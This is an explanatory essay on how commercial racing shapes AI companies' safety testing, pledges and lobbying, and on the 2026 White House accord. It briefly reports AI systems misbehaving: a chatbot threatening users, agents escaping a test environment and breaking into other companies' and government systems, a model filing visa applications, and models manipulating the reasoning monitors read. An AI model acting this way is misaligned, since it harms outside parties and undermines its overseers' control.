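Google's response to ChatGPT comes fairly close to such a comparison. Google had announced a chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but had let few outsiders use it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. CNBC reported that in December Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that Google had to be more conservative than a small start-up because wrong answers could damage its reputation. At about the same time, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". On 21 March 2023, less than 16 weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google opened public access to Bard, a chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA.

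Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible-innovation team, had overruled a risk assessment in which members of the team warned that Bard wasn't ready and could cause harm. Gennai answered that senior managers had seen the list of risks and approved a limited, experimental launch.

In an internal email quoted by the New York Times in April 2023, Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. His reason, the newspaper reported, was that the first company to launch a new kind of product often wins in the long term just because it started first. Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. Within ten days it had to limit conversations to five questions, because the chatbot had insulted and threatened users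 in longer ones.

Competition clearly led Google to release Bard sooner, but how much safety Google gave up is less clear, because it may have held LaMDA back partly to protect its search advertising, much as Arrow's monopolist has little reason to replace its own product. ChatGPT's popularity also showed Google that the public would put up with a chatbot's mistakes. Investors were less tolerant, and Google's parent, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February 2023 after people noticed a false claim about a telescope in an advertisement for Bard.

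### Testing in days instead of months

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. According to The Decoder, OpenAI published a new edition of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, shortly after these reports.

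OpenAI gave a different reason for testing faster. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and needed automated tests that could keep up. Experts would still do slower "deep dives". But deep dives aren't automatic under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) itself. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, asks for one if it wants more evidence.

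A company that tests 12 models a year for two weeks each spends as much time testing as one that tests a single model for 24 weeks, but it may miss dangers that take longer to find. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A two-week test would have missed them unless the automated tools were much better. OpenAI presumably releases models so often partly because its rivals do, so competition may shorten tests even if nobody at the company decides to be less careful.

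The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

OpenAI also wrote in the April 2025 framework that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reports that the statement drew immediate criticism.

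The full clause is narrower than that sentence. OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that a rival had developed or released such a system, and judge that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim. OpenAI says it would keep them more protective to avoid a race to the bottom.

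A hypothetical example illustrates the reasoning behind the clause. Suppose 100 people try to misuse an OpenAI model and its safeguards stop 90 of them. A rival then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, and 80 of those 90 people use it instead. OpenAI's safeguards now stop only 10 people from misusing AI, but inconvenience its honest customers as much as before.

This argument is reasonable for any one company, but it lets the least careful developer influence everyone else. If the rival's safeguards stopped 20 of the 100, OpenAI could weaken its own from stopping 90 to stopping 21 and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI would judge whether it had met that condition.

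OpenAI also takes rivals into account in ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning dangerous models that other companies have already released. The special conditions in the clause don't apply to that judgement, so a rival's carelessness could affect an OpenAI release without OpenAI invoking the clause.

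### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made its best-known safety promise in 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outstripped its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. This requirement applied regardless of what other companies were doing.

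Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

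The company still promises to delay "highly capable" models in some situations, depending on what its competitors are doing. For now, "highly capable" means that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
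| Every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| Competitors are close, and at least one can't show that it has contained the risk | No promise to delay |

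Anthropic doesn't list the fourth situation, but it follows from the other three and is probably the most likely, given how short leads are now. The July version of Anthropic's policy still included commitments related to competitors.

Competition was one of several reasons Anthropic gave for the change. Anthropic (2026) also said it was surprisingly hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies hadn't shown that the risk was high. The company added that the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that some of the stricter precautions might be impossible for one company to take alone. It cited a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

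A company without rivals would have had the same problems with tests and security, but it could have waited until someone solved them. Competition makes an open-ended pause much more expensive, so it probably influenced even the stated reasons that don't mention it.

Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a leading developer weakening a safety promise and naming its competitors as a reason. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. But Anthropic acted on a prediction. It admitted that the situation in which it paused and careless rivals did not "has not yet arisen", and it reported that the strictest precautions it had needed so far had come at a reasonable cost. The revision therefore shows that competition changed what Anthropic was willing to promise,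 but not that competition made any particular model more dangerous.

Anthropic also took on new duties. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and pay for an outside review if a report on a highly capable model omits important information. If it wants to go ahead mainly because rivals' models are already dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. A pause would have constrained the company more, but these duties are easier for outsiders to check because they can see whether Anthropic has published a report.

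### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks independent experts to grade AI companies on safety. In its summer 2025 AI Safety Index, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and xAI each got a D, and the Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that people can't control.

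The companies were competing in much the same market, so the range of grades suggests that their leaders still had a good deal of choice. A race between the companies could explain why they all got poor marks for preventing catastrophe, but so could the lack of a known solution. The grades depend partly on what each company publishes, so a careful but secretive company would do badly.

### Holding Mythos back

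Six weeks after it revised its policy, Anthropic gave the clearest example of a company showing restraint in a release. On 7 April 2026 it disclosed that its new model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, as Axios reports. A model with that ability would have attracted customers, but Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations. Nine weeks later it released a version of the next Mythos model to the public, with stronger safeguards.

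No law required the delay, and rivals were only months behind. But the delay probably hurt Anthropic less than it would have hurt a company with chips to spare. That spring, Anthropic had too little compute to serve all its existing customers. Its engineers also kept using the model, so it gave up some sales but not much of its research advantage. The announcement was good publicity too. Even so, a company that cared only about getting ahead would have found it easier to sell the model to at least some businesses at a high price.

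### OpenAI's partial pause

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. OpenAI paused some of its training, the first time it had done so because of safety concerns, according to Fortune (2026).

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for achieving goals, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It also began to monitor many more of its training runs and tests, which added about 20% to the compute they used. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

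OpenAI had another reason besides the breach. It was preparing to release a model called Astra, and on 7 August it concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of danger in cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

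Anthropic did not pause. Days before OpenAI announced its measures, Anthropic had published a 186-page report in which it argued that its existing safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that the two companies might have different release schedules just as both were preparing to sell shares. OpenAI therefore accepted a delay while its closest rival carried on, which a company won't do according to the simplest version of the racing argument.

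The delay was short, though. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026) and announced its release two days later, 27 days after the first warning (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Some training and testing had continued in the meantime, under stricter security. Because OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards before the release, it could say that it had followed its framework, but it also decided what counted as adequate. It was rewriting the framework at the time, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

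Some of the other work stopped for longer. OpenAI announced on a Friday in late October, about three months after it disclosed the breach, that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. By then OpenAI had cut off internet access for frontier training. It had also written in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of this kind.

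Fear of losing staff may have encouraged the pause. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. Several senior people had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. OpenAI also needed to avoid another break-in, which could have led to lawsuits or a government order like the one Anthropic had received in June. Competition for researchers and the threat of regulation can make a company more careful, even while competition for customers pushes it to hurry. Freedman expected the length of such pauses to depend on "market pressures" and on how hard it is to check a model's behaviour.

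### More than 1,200 signatures

A week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement about competitive pressure described in the previous section. More than 1,200 people signed it within about a day. They wanted the option to slow down later but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

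In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes Andrew Trask's comparison of the early signatures with the companies' staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Staff numbers usually include salespeople and lawyers, so the share among researchers was probably higher. Very few people from xAI signed.

Some signatories explained what they meant by pressure. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competition favours the companies or countries that hurry and "accept the most risk". His colleague Geoff Penington used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now partly wished they were harder to find. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AI could destroy civilisation, complained that the statement was too mild.

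Signing the statement was hardly an act of defiance, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 people on the *Pacing the Frontier* list chose to remain anonymous, perhaps because they worried about their careers or just didn't want strangers to contact them.

### Pachocki and Coxon

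Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the essay *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, three days after the company released Astra. Pachocki (2026) writes that no laboratory has solved the problems of making AI behave as intended, and of monitoring it, well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". One reason he gives is that OpenAI checks its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out during a task, and this is becoming less reliable as models learn to manipulate that reasoning or work without it.

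Pachocki also explains why OpenAI is working on AI that improves itself. The company believes "it is the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research", he writes, but he adds that this doesn't mean researchers collectively should greatly accelerate such work. This is unusually direct evidence that a leading developer is pursuing a dangerous line of research in order to keep up, because it comes from a senior person at the company.

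Pachocki gives another argument for speed, unrelated to profit, that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds the argument circular because its answer to dangerous AI is more powerful AI. Pachocki warns against using the argument as an excuse for recklessness and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. On the same day, though, OpenAI announced that its AI agents were doing 3.1 working days of research for every day its human researchers worked, and that it hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

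Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from huge quantities of data. In a post on X, he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reports that the post had more than 150 million views within two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also thought Anthropic was "trying its best".

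In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. That would be a problem even if the race were less close than they believed.

### Can insiders be believed?

The people giving these warnings know the pressure inside AI companies best, but many of them also own shares that could make them rich if the companies keep moving fast. A warning that AI could end humanity implies that AI is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon insisted that such fears were "not a marketing stunt" and that executives often express more fear in private than in the press.

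His own resignation is hard to explain as marketing. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI just as harshly. Pachocki, by contrast, gave up nothing by publishing his essay on his employer's website, and he also used it to praise Astra as much better aligned than the previous model.

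Insiders can fairly comfortably admit that their company is hurrying because its rivals are, since this explains the haste and puts much of the blame on someone else. Admitting that the company had shortened a particular test because a rival was about to launch would be much more damaging. New York State Assembly member Alex Bores, quoted by Axios, accused OpenAI of opposing mandatory outside audits in several states while warning the public about AI. Audits would be an obvious place to start if OpenAI wanted rules that would let everyone slow down together.

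The statements are good evidence that many people at these companies are afraid and feel that they can't slow down alone. They would be hard to explain otherwise, especially those that people from bitter rivals signed together. They are weaker evidence that competition has already made a particular model less safe. Coxon had every reason to give an example from Anthropic, but he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

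## How the companies shape the rules that bind them

If AI companies can't slow down alone, they need a rule that binds them all, and they have considerable influence over what it would contain. On 29 September 2026, the White House released safety commitments that company executives had helped draft. The same day, a Republican senator blocked a bill that would have let a government body set the standards. Critics call events like these regulatory capture, but much of their evidence also fits other explanations.

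### What counts as capture

The idea that rules can come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain is much older than AI. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), requiring evidence that rules repeatedly depart from the public interest in the industry's favour and that the industry intended and caused this. A weak rule isn't enough, because legislators can write one without industry influence.

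Suppose a government plans to make developers hand over each new model 45 days before release, then drops the plan. Companies may have argued that 45 days was too long, and officials may have agreed after hearing from everyone else. That is ordinary lobbying, which charities and trade unions also do. Or officials may have had to rely on the companies to know how long testing takes, and so could have made an honest mistake.

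Officials may also have dropped the plan before any lobbyist contacted them, because they feared a delay would hurt share prices. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1982 that governments often treat business gently because investment and jobs fall automatically when companies dislike a policy. The decision was capture if officials believed the rule would protect the public but gave it up because the companies pay for campaigns, might hire them later, or are the only people whose opinion they still respect.

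The plan disappears in all these cases, so its disappearance can't show which one happened. Kevin Wei and three colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts in 2024 how companies might capture AI policy. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academics.

### Money for lobbyists and elections

Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each, according to federal filings. OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023. These sums are tiny for such companies. At its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends $3 million on compute and infrastructure in about 40 minutes.

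Election spending is much larger. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates.

| Donor | Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others | Leading the Future, a super PAC | $125 million raised in 2025, by its own account | Electing candidates who favour light national rules over state laws |
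| Meta | Its own super PACs | $65 million planned for state races, as The New York Times reported in February 2026 | Electing state politicians friendly to AI |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million, in February 2026 | Supporting candidates who want AI safeguards |
| Brockman and his wife, Anna | MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump | $25 million in 2025 | Supporting Trump |

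Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act. Divided among all 435 House races, $125 million would come to less than $300,000 per race, but divided among 12 it would come to more than $10 million each. The spending may also influence politicians it doesn't target, who can see what happened to Bores and decide that sponsoring a safety bill isn't worth it.

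It is harder to show that donations change policy. In a 2016 experiment, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had an advocacy group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the group revealed that the visitors were donors. Donors evidently get more access, but the experiment didn't test whether anyone changed a vote afterwards.

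### State laws and federal pre-emption

With Congress deadlocked, the states have written most of the American rules on AI. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to have safety plans, outside audits and a means of shutting down a model. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic obtained amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

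A milder successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 with Anthropic's endorsement. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but the law doesn't require outside audits. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a milder version of Bores's bill in December 2025, after negotiating changes that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

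Pre-emption is the power of a federal law to override state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, with no federal safety standard to replace them. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to agree. Companies argue for pre-emption by saying that 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow, which is a fair point. But it doesn't explain support for this ban very well, because a strict national law would also have made the rules uniform, while the ban would have left developers with almost no AI-specific rules.

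The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposed ban on state AI laws. This heavy defeat for some of the richest companies in the world is hard to reconcile with the idea that they control Congress. The companies had more success with the president, who in December 2025 ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe fits the strict definition of capture somewhat better. In 2023 Sam Altman was touring the world calling for AI regulation. Documents obtained by TIME showed that OpenAI had meanwhile asked EU officials to soften the AI Act, and that several amendments it proposed appeared in the text the European Parliament approved that June. The officials may have found OpenAI's arguments persuasive, but the company was asking for weaker rules in private than its public statements suggested.

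### Research and the people who do it

Legislators who want a second opinion often turn to academics, many of whom have ties to the industry. *Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova et al., 2025) reviews the evidence on how Big Tech influences AI research. The share of new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 70% in 2020. Big Tech has regularly sponsored the main machine-learning conferences and a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. In 2025, seven of the 12 board members of NeurIPS, the best-known machine-learning conference, worked for companies.

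According to the review, the share of papers at two leading conferences with a Big Tech author also rose from 13% to 47% in the decade to 2018–19. Those figures come from a study of 100 highly cited papers by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, so they describe influential research, not everything the conferences published. Of the 1,428 papers at NeurIPS in 2019, 167 (about 12%) had a Google author.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues argue that these ties let companies set the field's agenda, and that this is one reason researchers concentrate on ever larger, general-purpose systems. Their short workshop paper makes a case against Big Tech, and most of its figures are from 2020 or earlier. Researchers might also have pursued scale because it worked. The counts of authors and sponsors show that companies could influence research, but not how often they changed its conclusions.

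Medicine has better evidence than AI on whether industry funding affects research conclusions. A 2017 Cochrane review of drug and device studies found that those with industry sponsors were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions. AI may be different, since companies publish many alarming findings about their own models. But a company can choose which findings to publish, and a regulator can't easily ask about research it doesn't know exists.

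### The accord of 29 September 2026

The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" came out of a White House lunch attended by about 20 executives and investors. Trump signed it with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Anthropic, Google and Meta. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were also at the White House, but neither company signed.

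Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four steps. Each company should:

1. run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into computer systems;
2. give an internal team the job of checking that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator make its own assessment of the controls;
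4. appoint an independent committee of its board of directors to oversee the work and receive the reports.

The companies wrote much of the voluntary accord on AI standards. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Zuckerberg said the executives had drafted a list of principles. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that some of the steps were things the companies already did or had promised to do.

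Each AI company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset its client. Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested the effect of this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but the true figure was 59%. The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that exceeded the limit, and the factories they audited began to pollute less. Errors in an audit of an AI company would be harder to catch, because there is no agreed measurement to repeat.

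The auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own directors. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty. The committee's usefulness will also depend on who chooses its members. OpenAI's existing safety committee can halt a release. At Meta, Zuckerberg's votes elect every director, so an independent committee could embarrass him but not overrule him for long.

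Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, mentioned "consequences" for companies that break it but did not specify them. Consumer law offers one possible means of enforcement, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public about what they do. But Duball notes that Trump left the Commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

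The administration has since added some supervision. Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It took its first action after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-October the task force had told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

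On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on a set of dates, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the end of the month, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards and "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee. The commitments remain voluntary, and auditors have no deadline to finish. One of the task force's vice chairs, Scott Kupor, used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the largest corporate backer of Leading the Future. He presumably knows the industry's point of view better than that of its critics, though his old job doesn't prove that he favours the industry.

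### The bill that the Senate did not vote on

On the morning of the White House lunch, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill on AI safety. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill's terms, almost all of which differ from the accord's.

| | The accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | The companies, meeting regularly | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
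| Who checks a model | The company's own team and an auditor it hires | The board, with access at least 45 days before release |
| Reporting | To a committee of the company's directors | Incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if they are an imminent threat to national security |
| Legal force | None | Enforceable standards |

The 45 days would have delayed OpenAI, though not by much. The company announced the release of Astra 27 days after it first warned how dangerous the model might be. If it had given the board access on the day of that warning, it would have had to wait another 18 days.

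Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the commerce committee, objected. Cruz said that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. The bill didn't yet have a number, so his objection was not unusual, and it doesn't show how other senators would have voted.

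Cruz said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported the same day that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

Brian Schatz, who sponsored Warner's bill with him, asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would really regulate themselves. The same IPOs give politicians a reason to be cautious about regulation, even if no company pays them. Data centres and AI shares have lifted growth and increased the savings of richer Americans, and a strict law could put some of that at risk. On the morning of the lunch, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth of a technology that will be bigger than the industrial revolution".

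### What outsiders learn from staff

Anyone supervising the companies has to find out what is happening inside them. In June an OpenAI agent broke into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Görgen recounts that OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox, and then omitted the case from its published list of incidents. OpenAI's agents had also accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the US stock-market regulator. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, discovered this after OpenAI had failed to notice it.

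On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had warned managers that models under test were poorly monitored, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Managers had told them that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. The newspaper had seen internal emails, without which the public would have known about the break-in but not the warnings.

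Ten days later, on 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

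The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

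An outsider can't tell from these statements who is right. A company that holds valuable and dangerous technology needs rules about confidential information, and even people with good motives can break them. But if OpenAI's account is correct, the company being evaluated still decides what its staff may tell the evaluator, and can dismiss those who say more. Other employees don't know exactly where the limit was, so the cautious ones will probably say less than the rules allow. The auditors hired under the accord will need the same kind of staff to speak frankly.

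California's SB 53 protects safety staff at large developers who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to a manager who can deal with it. Private evaluators such as METR aren't on that list.

### Companies that want different rules

The companies often disagree about regulation, which makes it harder to claim that the industry has captured the government. Anthropic's $20 million and Leading the Future's $125 million support opposite policies. The day before the accord, Amodei gave Thune suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

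The rival camps accuse each other of regulatory capture. In October 2025 Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The worry is that safety rules protect large companies from smaller competitors. A $10 million compliance bill would be 0.02% of OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $50 million. This argument is weak against SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It would be stronger against a licensing system that covered all developers.

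Companies that disagree about some rules can still capture regulation on the points where they agree. Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to write safety standards. Görgen reports that it would also decide how companies report incidents. If legislators later copied its standards into law, the three largest developers would have settled most of the details before anyone else saw a draft.

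Some companies have supported binding laws and deserve some credit for it, though how much depends largely on what the law would cost them. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that it and other leading developers already followed many of the practices the bill required, so the law would mostly stop rivals from dropping them. Anthropic's support for letting the government block unsafe releases is more convincing, because the export controls of June 2026 had shown how expensive that power could be for Anthropic.

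Regulators also need the companies' expertise, because a rule written without it might require tests that don't work. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," Trump told reporters. The difficulty is real, but regulators can take the companies' advice without depending on them if they keep staff who can tell whether the advice is sound or just suits the companies.

### Capture or agreement?

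Officials who share the industry's views may have held them all along, and donors may just be helping those officials win. Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025, months before Leading the Future existed, so the group's money can't explain that decision. Musk's spending on the 2024 election might have played a part. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice-President JD Vance also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

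A change in officials' position after a company intervened would be stronger evidence of capture if they had learned nothing new. Early drafts of the accord could help show whether this happened. If officials had asked for a public body to receive the audits and then gave way, the companies' influence would be plain. If nobody in the government ever asked, it would be more likely that officials agreed with the companies or weren't interested. Records of meetings would also help, as the documents about OpenAI's lobbying in Europe did.

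Independent experts disagree about the accord, so their opinions are a less useful guide. Rugaber and colleagues quote two computer scientists at the University of Southern California. Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced room for innovation with regulation, while Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing".

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the strongest case for capture is the attempt to suspend state laws for ten years, because the companies' intention was clear and the public benefit was not, though the attempt failed in the Senate. The accord is weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies could easily accept its terms and the president didn't want to regulate them anyway. The government's response to a breach would be better evidence. If an auditor reported in 2027 that a company's controls didn't work, and the company released its next model anyway,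 a government that had only shared the industry's optimism in 2026, rather than been captured, would have a reason to change its mind.

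## Proposals to change who controls AI or how fast it develops

Most proposals to reform the AI industry are meant either to spread control among more people or to slow development, and each aim can hinder the other. Having more independent developers may speed up the race, while an agreement among the leading developers to slow down may entrench them. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman pursue both aims in OpenAI's post of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable AI should become. They write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", but they also want the competitors to agree on those limits.

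### Antitrust enforcement

Antitrust authorities can block mergers, ban particular practices or make a company sell part of itself. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the usual reasons for using these powers on AI. CSET argues that competition makes established companies improve their products, and that a country with a variety of AI developers copes better with economic disruption and technological surprises. It expects the industry to become less competitive as things stand.

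In the most important American case so far, a federal judge, Amit Mehta, found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its stake in Anthropic, but dropped the Anthropic demand in March 2025 because it feared unintended consequences for a young industry. Six months later Mehta let Google keep Chrome but barred it from exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its AI app, Gemini. The case had taken nearly five years, and ChatGPT was released during that time.

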